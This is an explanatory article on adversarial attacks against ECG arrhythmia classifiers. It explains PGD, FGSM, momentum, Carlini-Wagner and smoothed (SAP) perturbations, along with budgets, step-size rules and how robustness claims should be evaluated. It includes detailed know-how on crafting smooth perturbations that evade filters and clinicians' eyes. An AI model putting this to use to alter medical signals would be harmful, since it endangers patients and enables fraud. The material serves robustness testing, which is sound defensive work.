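# Adversarial attacks on ECG classifiers, and how the choice of attack changes what counts as robust

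## ECG classifiers, adversarial examples and what a robustness claim says

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken with electrodes on the skin. Doctors read it to find arrhythmias (disturbances of the heart's rhythm), and neural networks now do some of this work in hospitals and on wearable devices. Like image classifiers, these networks can give a wrong answer with high confidence when someone makes a small, carefully computed change to the signal. The altered signal is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) took a network with an average accuracy of 0.88 and changed its answer on 74% of the test ECGs it had classified correctly.

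Researchers test ECG classifiers mainly with two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can change every point of the signal independently, while smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP), which Han and colleagues designed for ECGs, allows only smoothed changes. *CPR* (2025), a paper on robust ECG analysis, still defines the problem in terms of these two attacks. Neither attack is stronger on every classifier, so a classifier that looks robust under one can look fragile under the other.

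### From heartbeat to label

*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) describes the three marks that each healthy heartbeat leaves on an ECG trace. The P wave is a low bump that appears when the atria, the heart's upper chambers, activate electrically. The QRS complex is a tall, narrow spike that appears when the ventricles, the lower chambers, activate, and the T wave appears as they recover. The R peak is the top of the spike, and the RR interval is the time from one R peak to the next.

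Atrial fibrillation (AF) is a common arrhythmia in which the atria fire without coordination. On an ECG, the P waves disappear, small irregular waves may replace them, and the RR intervals become irregular. Clifford, Liu and colleagues (2017) note in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* that noise obscures the RR intervals less than the atrial waves, because the R peak is the largest feature of the trace. But other arrhythmias also have irregular RR intervals, so these alone are not enough to diagnose AF.

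A lead is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from one arrangement of electrodes. A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, while a watch or hand-held recorder usually has one. The device measures the voltage at a fixed sampling rate, and the classifier receives only the resulting list of numbers. Thirty seconds of one lead at 300 Hz (300 measurements a second) gives 9,000 numbers.

Most ECG classifiers are convolutional networks. The one in *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018) is small enough to trace step by step. Its first layer slides 32 kernels, which are short patterns of weights, along the signal. Each kernel covers five samples, or 40 milliseconds at the paper's sampling rate of 125 Hz. At every position, the layer multiplies the samples by the kernel's weights and adds up the products, so the output is large wherever the trace resembles the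 kernel. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones. In between, pooling layers keep only the largest value in each window of five and move the window two places at a time, which roughly halves the length of the output. After five blocks, each value depends on a long stretch of the original beat. Two further layers combine these values into one score per class, and a softmax step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the label.

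### The three datasets

Most tests of attacks on ECG classifiers use one or more of three public datasets.

| Dataset | Leads | Sampling rate | One input | Classes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet/CinC 2017 | 1 | 300 Hz | 9 to about 60 seconds | normal, AF, other rhythm, noise | 8,528 public recordings |
| MIT-BIH heartbeats, preprocessed | 1 | 125 Hz | a single beat | normal, supraventricular, ventricular, fusion, unknown | 109,446 beats |
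| CPSC2018 | 12 | 500 Hz | 6 to 60 seconds | normal, AF and seven other abnormalities | 6,877 recordings |

The PhysioNet recordings come from a hand-held device made by AliveCor, and the organisers held back a further 3,658 for scoring. The labels have changed over time. Clifford and colleagues first listed 46 recordings as noise and announced that they were re-scoring the least trustworthy labels, since a single expert had done all the classification. PhysioNet (2017) was on version 3 of the data by October 2017, and Han and colleagues count 279 noise recordings in the same 8,528. *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network*, a June 2026 paper, still gives the original numbers for normal rhythm and AF. Two papers that report results on "PhysioNet 2017" can therefore be using different labels for the same recordings.

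The MIT-BIH beats come from recordings of only 47 people, sampled at 360 Hz. Kachuee and colleagues resampled one lead to 125 Hz, scaled each ten-second window to run from 0 to 1, and located the R peaks. Around each peak they cut out a piece 1.2 times as long as the typical RR interval, then filled the rest of the input with zeros. A classifier of these pieces relies mainly on the shape of one beat, and the input contains almost no information about irregular timing across beats, so robustness on this dataset does not show that a model is robust at recognising rhythms. *Inter-Patient ECG Classification with Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the industry standard behind the five classes recommends taking training and test beats from different patients.

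The CPSC2018 recordings come from 11 Chinese hospitals, according to *RT-AFNet*, a paper on detecting atrial fibrillation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) dropped 477 recordings that had more than one diagnosis and used the remaining 6,400.

### How a small change does so much

Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each network weight or signal sample changes. Training uses the rates for the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attack keeps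 the weights fixed and uses the rates for the samples to adjust the signal so that the loss rises.

The signal that the attacker adds is the perturbation, written δ. The budget ε caps it at every sample:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_t |\delta_t| \le \epsilon$$

The expression on the left is the maximum norm, the size of the largest change at any single sample. It doesn't limit how many samples change, so an attack can combine many small changes. If all 9,000 samples of a recording affect the loss equally, an attacker who moves each one by ε in the direction that increases the loss adds up 9,000 small effects. Random noise of the same size moves about half the samples in the opposite direction, so most of the effects cancel, typically leaving a total of about √9,000, or 95, times one effect. The deliberate perturbation is then about 95 times as effective as the random one. In real networks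 the samples don't all matter equally, and the calculation holds only for small changes, but it shows why an attack can succeed at a size where random noise does nothing.

Budgets are in whatever units the classifier receives, so comparing them directly can mislead. *SCAR* (2025) gives 10 microvolts as an example of the limits common in ECG attack research. The PhysioNet files cover a range of ±5 millivolts, according to *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Using 1D Convolutional Neural Network*, so that limit is a thousandth of the full range. Wiedeman and Wang test budgets as high as 100 on the PhysioNet recordings. Chen and colleagues stop at 0.3 on MIT-BIH, but this smaller number may still allow a large change. If the beats run from 0 to 1, as in Kachuee's recipe, 0.3 is nearly a third of the trace's full height.

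A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient exactly, while a black-box attacker can use only the classifier's outputs. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* applied black-box attacks to a heart-rhythm classifier. Robustness tests normally give the attacker white-box access because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains, a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

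Ordinary recording noise is much cruder than an adversarial perturbation. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, cleaned the ECGs of 2,678 people and added real recordings of baseline drift, electrode movement and body motion. The combined noise had between a tenth and a third of the signal's power. A network trained on images of the clean signals lost up to 0.18 in F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Training on signals with the same kind of noise reduced the loss to around 0.05 or less. The networks and data differ too much for a direct comparison with Han's 74%, but the harm here was moderate even though the noise was plainly visible.

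Adding a little noise does not undo an adversarial perturbation. Han and colleagues made 1,000 variants of a successful adversarial example by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them.

### Who would alter an ECG

The proposed motives for these attacks are mostly financial. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expect insurers to require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying. A clinic that could alter the algorithm's input could then bill for treatment that the patient does not need. A company running a drug trial could also alter inputs to shift a result that an algorithm measures. Han and colleagues apply both ideas to ECGs and add attacks on devices, such as pacemakers and defibrillators,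 that act on an ECG with no human review. There is already pressure to rely on unreviewed readings. *ECGadv* (2019) points to the cost of cardiologists' time and to ECG products based on deep learning that the US Food and Drug Administration had already cleared.

All of this is conjecture. Finlayson and colleagues title their own cases "Hypothetical examples", and those cases concern medical images. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Matthew Lungren of Stanford objected that "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". Wiedeman and Wang imagine malware that intercepts the signal between the recorder and the classifier, but Han's team conceded that an attacker would need direct access to the device's data and was unlikely to get it, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

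Adversarial testing is useful even if no such attacker ever appears. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it.

### What a claim has to name

Wiedeman and Wang point out that "robust" has no agreed meaning in machine learning. In other work it refers to performance under poor lighting or on data from a new source. A claim that an ECG classifier is robust to attack can be checked only if it specifies the classifier, the data, the attack and the budget. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the attacker's goal and knowledge, because without them no experiment could contradict the claim. In Han's attack, the goal was any wrong label for most recordings, but the label "normal" for AF recordings, since a missed AF can lead to a stroke.

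Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered recordings that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a named attack at a named budget. Worst-case accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Some papers report other scores. Chen and colleagues, for example, multiply clean accuracy by the average accuracy over a range of budgets, so their score is not the share of recordings classified correctly at any single budget.

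A user of the classifier would like to know its worst-case accuracy, but no attack measures it. For example, the classifier might label nine of ten recordings correctly and then be tested with two attacks, A and B, that have the same budget.

| Recordings | Unaltered | Under attack A | Under attack B | Under the worst perturbation in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
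| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4, 5, 6 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 8, 9 | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **60%** | **50%** | **20%** |

A tester who runs only attack A reports a robust accuracy of 60%, and one who runs only attack B reports 50%. Both figures are correct for the attack used, but they overestimate worst-case accuracy. When an attack makes the classifier mislabel a recording, it proves that a harmful perturbation exists. When it fails, the recording may be safe, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that works, as both attacks did with recording 7. Missed perturbations can only raise the measured accuracy, so accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the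 budget can make the classifier mislabel a given recording. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs are often computationally infeasible even for networks of modest size.

A tester can still tighten the upper bound by counting a recording as correct only if the classifier gets it right under both attacks. That leaves recordings 7, 8 and 9, or 30%, well below the accuracy under even the stronger attack alone, because A and B fail on different recordings. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each example this way. They also warn that no attack is strongest on every model, because each relies on assumptions that a particular model may not meet.

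## Setting up an iterated gradient attack on an ECG

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack that uses a classifier's gradients. It computes the gradient of the loss L once, for a recording x with true label y, and then moves every sample by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

Here f is the classifier, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. If the loss were linear in the signal, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more. The change in the loss would be the sum of g_t·δ_t over all samples, where g_t is the gradient at sample t. Each term is at most ε·|g_t|, and moving every sample by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign reaches that limit. Ma (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*,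 bases a defence on this limit. For a small enough change, each class score in Ma's networks is a linear function of the signal, so a perturbation can shift it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Ma's training method penalises that sum relative to the score.

Over the whole budget the loss usually curves, and the direction that raised it at the start may lower it further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

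$$x'_i = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_{i-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x'_{i-1}), y))\}$$

The step size is α, and the number of steps is T. If a sample has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping resets it to the nearest value within ε of the original. Han and colleagues start from the unaltered recording, so x′₀ = x, and use the signal after the last step as the adversarial example.

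### Three steps by hand

Take a "recording" of four samples, x = (0, 4, 1, 0), and a toy classifier that gives the right label whenever this score is positive:

$$s(x) = x_2 - x_1 + 10(x_3 - 1.4)^2 + 0.1x_4 - 2.5$$

The unaltered signal has a score s of 3.1. The loss rises as s falls, so the attack moves each sample in the direction that lowers s. The example below runs PGD for three steps with a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.5.

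| Step | Direction of each sample | Total change before clipping | Total change after clipping | New signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, −, +, − | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | the same | 0.5, 3.5, 1.5, −0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | +, −, −, − | 1, −1, 0, −1 | the same | 1, 3, 1, −1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | +, −, +, − | 1.5, −1.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 1, −1, 0.5, −1 | 1, 3, 1.5, −1 | −0.5 |

The score is negative after the third step, and the classifier gives the wrong label. FGSM fails on the same signal with the same budget. It moves all four samples by 1 in a single step, to (1, 3, 2, −1), where the score is still 3.0.

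The third sample accounts for the difference between FGSM and PGD. Its best value for the attacker is 1.4, and FGSM moves it from 1 to 2, well past that. PGD overshoots only to 1.5, but then moves back too far in the second step, so the score rises from 0.55 to 1.0 before it falls again. Because a later step can be worse than an earlier one, checking the label after every step may catch successes that checking only the final signal would miss. A smaller step size also helps here. With α = 0.2 and five steps, the third sample settles at 1.4 and the score reaches −0.6, the lowest value the budget allows.

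### Where the square waves come from

The fourth sample has only a tenth of the first sample's influence on the score, but PGD moves it just as far because the sign function discards the size of each sample's gradient. On a full recording, neighbouring samples often have gradients of the same sign, so they move together by the same amount. Where the sign flips, one sample goes up and the next goes down. After enough steps, the perturbation becomes a square wave, with many stretches lying flat at +ε or −ε and jumps of up to 2ε between neighbouring samples.

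FGSM can change each ECG sample only by −ε or ε, or by zero where the gradient is exactly zero. PGD allows more values. Han's team used ε = 10 and α = 1, so each change is one of the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10. Smaller steps add values in between, but clipping still leaves a sample's change at −ε or ε if its gradient keeps the same sign.

Han and colleagues call these sharp jumps between neighbouring samples physiologically implausible. The recorder would also have removed them. According to PhysioNet, the AliveCor device band-pass filters its recordings to 0.5–40 Hz, and at 300 samples a second the jumps contain much higher frequencies. They are easiest to see between beats, where a real trace is nearly flat. Han's team responded by smoothing the perturbation, which made it harder for clinicians to spot.

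### Step size and number of steps

Each step moves a sample by at most α. After T steps from the unaltered recording, no sample can be more than αT from its original value, whatever the budget. This gives a simple rule for the reach of the attack:

$$\alpha T \ge \epsilon$$

If αT is smaller than ε, the attack cannot use the whole budget, and the reported accuracy is for a budget of αT. Even if αT = ε, a sample that reverses direction cannot reach the edge of the budget. In the example above, the third sample travelled 1.5 in total but ended only 0.5 from its starting point. Han's 20 steps of 1 add up to 20, twice the budget of 10. Wiedeman and Wang also take 20 steps and set α to a tenth of the budget, so their steps add up to twice the budget at every ε they test.

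If the step size and number of steps stay fixed while the budget grows, the attack may not be able to use all of it. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) kept α at 1 and T at 20 while they raised ε from 5 to 25. Accuracy fell at first and then stayed level, which they took as a sign of good robustness. But their attack could not move any sample by more than 20, so it was the same attack at ε = 20 and ε = 25, and any classifier would have had the same accuracy at both. The curve may flatten even earlier, since few samples move in one direction for all 20 steps.

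The same paper prints a clipping rule that limits how far the signal can move from the previous step instead of from the original recording. With α = 1 that limit would never take effect, and the tests at all five budgets would be identical. Since accuracy did fall at first, the code probably clipped around the original recording, as Han's does. Anyone repeating the test from the printed formula would run a different attack.

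A step can also be too large for the budget. Ma gives 0.01 as the default step size and uses 100 steps for testing. At a budget of 0.1 on MIT-BIH, the change to a sample can reach the limit in ten steps, which leaves 90 for corrections. On CPSC2018, Ma tests budgets as small as 0.001. If the default applied there, each step was ten times the budget, so every step set the change to +0.001 or −0.001 at each sample with a nonzero gradient, and the attack never tried a value in between. That may not matter when the loss is close to linear over such a small range. Ma's undefended network got almost nothing right at a budget of 0.01, where a single step covers the distance from the original value to the limit. On a defended network with a more irregular loss, coarse steps are more likely to miss a perturbation that would succeed.

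The attack can instead adjust its own step size. Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro (2024), in *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram*, tested an AF detector with only ten steps of APGD, a variant that starts with large steps to explore and shortens them when progress stalls. APGD removes the need to choose α, but the tester must still allow enough steps for the attack to converge.

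More steps take more computing time, since each one needs a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. In adversarial training (training on attacked signals), the attack runs again for every batch of data. Ma used 10 or 20 steps for this training, and estimated that 100 steps on CPSC2018 would take 60 hours per model and 660 hours for the full search for the best setting. A test attacks each recording only once per budget, so there is much less reason to limit the number of steps. The usual advice is to add steps until accuracy stops falling, which is one of several checks for a failed attack.

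### Random starts and restarts

An attack that starts from x follows the same path every time, so running it again will not help if the gradient at x is zero or points the wrong way. A random start first moves every sample by a random amount between −ε and ε, and PGD continues from there. Eriksson and colleagues use a random start.

A random start makes the reach rule stricter. A sample that starts at −ε may have to move to +ε, so αT should be at least 2ε. The settings used by Han's team and by Wiedeman and Wang would just meet this rule, though Han's attack does not start at random.

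With random starts, a tester can repeat the attack several times and count a recording as misclassified if any run succeeds. If each run independently had a 30% chance of finding a harmful perturbation on some recording, five runs would find one with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real runs are less independent, because different starts often lead to similar perturbations. Five runs of 20 steps take as long as one run of 100 steps. The single long run is a better use of that time if the loss is still rising at step 20, while restarts are better if the loss has levelled off by then in each run.

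### The loss and the target

PGD can raise any loss that has a gradient. Eriksson and colleagues use two-class cross-entropy because their detector only has to separate AF from everything else. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradients of cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds some of them to zero, and samples with a zero gradient do not move. Small gradients cause no trouble as long as they keep their sign. An alternative loss is the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the logit of the right class. Logits are the raw scores just before the softmax step, and their gradients do not shrink as confidence grows.

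For an ensemble (several networks whose probabilities the classifier averages), the tester must also decide which loss to attack. Wiedeman and Wang, who tested ensembles of three networks, considered raising the loss of the averaged probabilities but found it impractical because every step requires gradients through all three networks. They instead attacked the average of the three separate losses, which is never smaller than the loss of the averaged probabilities, and used one network's gradient at each step in turn. Over 20 steps, each network supplies only six or seven gradients. This saves time, but raising the average of the separate losses does not guarantee that the loss of the averaged probabilities also rises, so an attack with full gradients might find more errors than theirs did.

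An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and raises the loss for the right one. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label t, so it lowers the loss for t and the plus sign in the update becomes a minus:

$$x'_i = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_{i-1} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x'_{i-1}), t))\}$$

With only two classes, as in Eriksson's detector, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. With more classes, the choice should depend on the harm the tester is worried about. Han's overall success rate of 74% mixes the two types, since only the AF recordings had a target label. Shao and colleagues ran SAP as an untargeted attack. A tester who wants the tightest bound on worst-case accuracy can also target each wrong label in turn, and count a recording as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly after every run. This takes three runs per recording on PhysioNet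 2017 and eight on CPSC2018. It sometimes finds errors that a single untargeted run misses, because raising the loss for the right label does not steer the attack toward any particular wrong label.

### Padding and leads

Recordings differ in length, but most networks take batches of equal-length inputs, so researchers pad shorter recordings with zeros. Wiedeman and Wang pad every PhysioNet recording to 60 seconds, or 18,000 samples. A nine-second recording has only 2,700 real samples, so 85% of its input is padding. Shao and colleagues add equal numbers of zeros to both ends of shorter recordings to reach 9,000 samples, and keep only the first 9,000 samples of longer ones.

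As printed, the update in both papers applies to the whole input, including the padding. An attack can therefore perturb samples where the device recorded nothing, and these extra samples may make short recordings look more fragile than they are. The simplest remedy is to multiply the perturbation by a mask that is one on real samples and zero on padding. Ma put a mask into the CPSC2018 network itself. That network pads recordings to 33,792 samples and then averages its internal features over the real part only, so the length of the padding doesn't influence the label. The padding can still affect features near the ends of the recording, which may depend on neighbouring zeros.

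With several leads, the budget normally applies to each sample of each lead separately. But in a standard 12-lead ECG, the machine computes four of the six limb leads from the other two. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. Perturbing all 12 leads independently breaks these relations, and a simple subtraction would reveal the tampering. Ma removed the four computed leads and attacked the remaining eight, which avoids the problem. A tester with a 12-lead classifier could perturb leads I and II and recompute the other four limb leads. If lead I then moves down by ε and lead II moves up by ε, lead III changes by 2ε, the largest change possible. The tester therefore has to say whether the budget also covers the computed leads.

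### What a budget is in microvolts

Han's budget of 10 may well be smaller in voltage than Ma's 0.1, because the two classifiers receive numbers on different scales.

The PhysioNet 2017 files store each measurement as a whole number. Each recording comes with a header file, and headers in this format give the gain, the number of units per millivolt. At a gain of 1,000, one unit is 1 microvolt and ε = 10 is 10 microvolts, the same figure that *SCAR* gives as a common limit. If instead the 65,536 values of a 16-bit file were spread evenly over ±5 millivolts, one unit would be only 0.15 microvolts and ε = 10 would be about 1.5 microvolts. Even with the right gain, the conversion holds only if the classifier receives the stored numbers without further scaling. Wiedeman and Wang state that they scale the signal exactly as Han's team did, so the budgets of these two studies are at least comparable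 with each other.

On normalised data, the voltage that ε represents varies from patient to patient. Ma divides each CPSC2018 lead by its own largest absolute value. A budget of 0.01 is then 15 microvolts on a lead that peaks at 1.5 millivolts and 4 microvolts on one that peaks at 0.4 millivolts, even if both leads come from the same recording. A single tall artefact raises the limit for the whole lead. To convert ε back to microvolts, a tester needs the original maximum of every lead, which the normalised signal no longer contains. The preprocessed MIT-BIH beats have the same problem, since Kachuee's method scales each window separately.

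| Study and dataset | Scale of the input | Budgets | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han, PhysioNet 2017 | stored units, if not rescaled | 10 | 10 µV at 1 µV per unit |
| Wiedeman and Wang, PhysioNet 2017 | the same as Han's | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 µV at 1 µV per unit |
| Ma, MIT-BIH | 0 to 1 | scored up to 0.1 | up to 100 µV if the window spans 1 mV |
| Ma, CPSC2018 | −1 to 1, each lead separately | scored up to 0.01 | up to 10 µV if the lead peaks at 1 mV |
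| Wiedeman and Wang, CPSC2018 | −1 to 1 | 0.025 to 0.175 | 25 to 175 µV if a value of 1 stands for 1 mV |
| Eriksson, PTB-XL (12-lead) | not stated | 0.001 to 0.5 | no conversion possible |

On these assumptions, a budget of 0.1 on MIT-BIH is ten times as large as a budget of 10 on PhysioNet 2017. On CPSC2018, Wiedeman and Wang's smallest budget is 2.5 times the largest included in Ma's score. Ma also reports accuracy at budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, but only 0.05 appears in both studies.

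Two tests can differ in severity even at equal voltages. A single MIT-BIH beat has 187 samples, while Ma's CPSC2018 input has eight leads of 33,792 samples each, or about 270,000 numbers including padding. The same change per sample can do more damage to the larger input because small effects add up over more samples. A budget in microvolts lets readers compare the size of the changes, but comparing the robustness of two classifiers also requires the same recordings and preprocessing.

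### Momentum and the Carlini-Wagner attack

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) is PGD with a memory of earlier gradients. At each step it divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, adds the running total from previous steps multiplied by a decay factor μ, and moves in the direction of the result:

$$m_i = \mu\, m_{i-1} + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x'_{i-1}), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x'_{i-1}), y)\|_1}, \qquad x'_i = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_{i-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(m_i)\}$$

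With μ = 0, this is ordinary PGD. With μ = 1, all earlier gradients count in full, so one gradient in the opposite direction may not be enough to reverse a sample's movement. In the toy example, the third sample would continue from 1.5 to 2 in the second step and then return to 1.5, so the attack ends at the same signal as PGD. Momentum is useful when gradients fluctuate from step to step, and testers often use it for perturbations they plan to try on a different classifier. A common setting is α = ε/T, which only just satisfies the reach rule, so a sample that reverses even once can no longer reach the edge. The method still moves samples by the sign, so it also produces square waves.

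The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Its untargeted form minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where z_y is the logit of the right class and the z_i are those of the others. The first term is the sum of the squared changes. The second falls as the best wrong class catches up with the right one, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by κ, a margin that the tester chooses. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack usually searches for a value that is just large enough to change the label. There is no sign step, so samples with little influence barely move and the perturbation doesn't take the form of a square wave. Ma preferred PGD because the tester can set its noise level directly, which makes it easy to plot accuracy against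 the budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead gives a different size of perturbation for each recording, and a tester who wants robust accuracy at a given ε has to count the recordings whose perturbation stays within it. Since the attack minimises squared changes and not the largest one, that count can miss recordings that PGD would turn. Shao and colleagues describe the white-box attack in *ECGadv* as a relative of this method, with a term in the objective that rewards smoothness.

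## Setting up a smoothed attack on an ECG

PGD changes the ECG samples directly. Smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP) instead adjusts a separate signal of the same length, θ, and adds a blurred copy of θ to the recording. The classifier's loss is computed on the altered recording, so each step of the attack accounts for the blurring. Han, Hu and colleagues later published a journal version of their work, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

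### The underlying signal and its kernels

The blurring is a convolution, which replaces each sample of θ with a weighted average of that sample and its neighbours. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped list of 2K + 1 numbers:

$$v[m] = \frac{\exp\left(-(m-K-1)^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{2K+1}\exp\left(-(i-K-1)^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

The standard deviation σ controls how quickly the weights fall off from the middle. If σ is close to zero, nearly all the weight is on the middle sample and θ barely changes. If σ is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to a simple average. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to one.

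Han's team blur θ with five kernels separately and average the results:

$$x_{adv}(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta \circledast K(s_i, \sigma_i)$$

The kernel sizes s are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples, and the matching values of σ are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Since convolution is linear, this is the same as blurring θ once with the average of the five kernels, which has 19 weights:

| Distance from the middle (samples) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
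|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (on each side) | 16.5% | 13.1% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

If one sample of θ is 10 and the rest are zero, the ECG changes by 1.65 at that sample, by 1.31 at each adjacent sample, and by less and less up to nine samples away.

These weights limit how much neighbouring samples of the perturbation can differ. If every value of θ lies between −ε and ε, the difference is at most ε times the total rise and fall of the weights. The weights climb from zero to 0.165 and drop back to zero, a total of 0.33, so the limit is 0.33ε, compared with 2ε for PGD. PGD can go from +ε to −ε in one sample, but SAP needs at least 19, because its perturbation reaches ε only where all 19 values of θ under the kernel equal ε.

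### Updating θ

The update is PGD's, applied to θ:

$$\theta'_i = \text{Clip}_{0,\epsilon}\{\theta'_{i-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\theta L(f(x_{adv}(\theta'_{i-1})), y))\}$$

θ is clipped around zero because it is a change to the ECG, not an ECG itself. Because the kernels are symmetric, the chain rule gives the gradient for θ as the gradient for the ECG samples, blurred with the same weights. Each step therefore computes the gradient as PGD does, blurs it, and takes the signs. If neighbouring samples have gradients of opposite sign, the blur mostly cancels them, and θ moves in the direction that raises the loss over the whole neighbourhood.

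θ itself may still be a square wave, since the sign function moves each of its samples by the full α. Only the blurred copy reaches the classifier.

Han and colleagues initialize θ with the perturbation from 20 steps of ordinary PGD on the recording, with ε = 10 and α = 1, rather than with zero. They then run 40 steps on θ with the same budget and step size, which is enough to move a sample of θ from one edge of the budget to the other and back. Wiedeman and Wang give SAP the same 20 steps as PGD, enough for one crossing. Han's full attack needs 60 gradients, so comparing it with the 20-step PGD it started from gives SAP three times the computation.

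Shao and colleagues write the attack as t steps of PGD followed by t′ steps on the smoothed perturbation. They use t = 20 and t′ = 40 for testing, and 5 of each for adversarial training. They treat the attack with t′ = 0 as plain PGD. In Han's definition the smoothing does not accumulate, although Shao and colleagues describe a larger t′ as more smoothing. Each step blurs the current θ afresh with the same kernels, so the limit of 0.33ε on jumps is the same after one step as after forty. Extra steps optimise the perturbation further. When Shao's team raised t′ from 0 to 10, their classifiers made fewer errors, and further steps changed little. One possible explanation is that the smoothing applies in full as soon as t′ is above zero, and that ten steps achieve most of what the smoothed attack can.

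The paper's final formula adds the last δ to the recording without blurring it. Code that followed this formula would optimise a smooth perturbation but then add the unblurred square wave to the recording.

### Smoothing a finished perturbation

A tester could get a smooth perturbation with less computation by running PGD and blurring the result. Han's SAP starts from that blurred result, because its initial θ is a finished PGD perturbation. Its 40 steps can then recover effectiveness that the attack lost to blurring.

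The damage can be severe. Suppose a classifier's loss is linear in the signal, and its gradient repeats 3, −1, −1 along the whole recording. Suppose also that the budget is 1 and the kernel is a simple average of three samples.

| Attack | Change to each group of three samples | Change in the loss per group |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | +1, −1, −1 | +5 |
| PGD, blurred afterwards | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3 |
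| SAP | +1, +1, +1 | +1 |

With gradients of 3, −1 and −1, PGD follows the sign of each and raises the loss by 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Two of its three changes are negative, so blurring turns the perturbation into a small constant decrease, which lowers the loss. SAP blurs the gradient first. The average is positive, so θ goes up everywhere, and the loss rises by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. This is less than PGD's increase before blurring, but SAP finds the perturbation that raises the loss most after smoothing. A classifier that withstands blurred PGD perturbations may therefore still be vulnerable to other smooth ones.

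### Why SAP's perturbations lie inside PGD's budget

Write h for the 19 averaged weights. All of them are positive and they add up to one. The perturbation at sample n is a weighted average of values of θ, each between −ε and ε, so

$$|\delta_n| = \Big|\sum_k h_k\,\theta_{n-k}\Big| \le \sum_k h_k\,|\theta_{n-k}| \le \epsilon \sum_k h_k = \epsilon$$

An average can't be larger than the largest value that goes into it. Near the ends of the recording, where part of the kernel extends past the edge and covers only zeros, the remaining weights add up to less than one, so the perturbation still stays within ε. PGD can therefore produce every perturbation that SAP can at the same ε, as well as some that SAP can't, such as those that jump by 2ε between neighbouring samples.

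With the same ε, loss and signal limits, the highest loss within PGD's budget is therefore at least as high as the highest loss SAP can reach, so a fully optimised PGD attack is never weaker than SAP. Likewise, worst-case accuracy over all perturbations in the budget is never higher than over the smooth ones alone.

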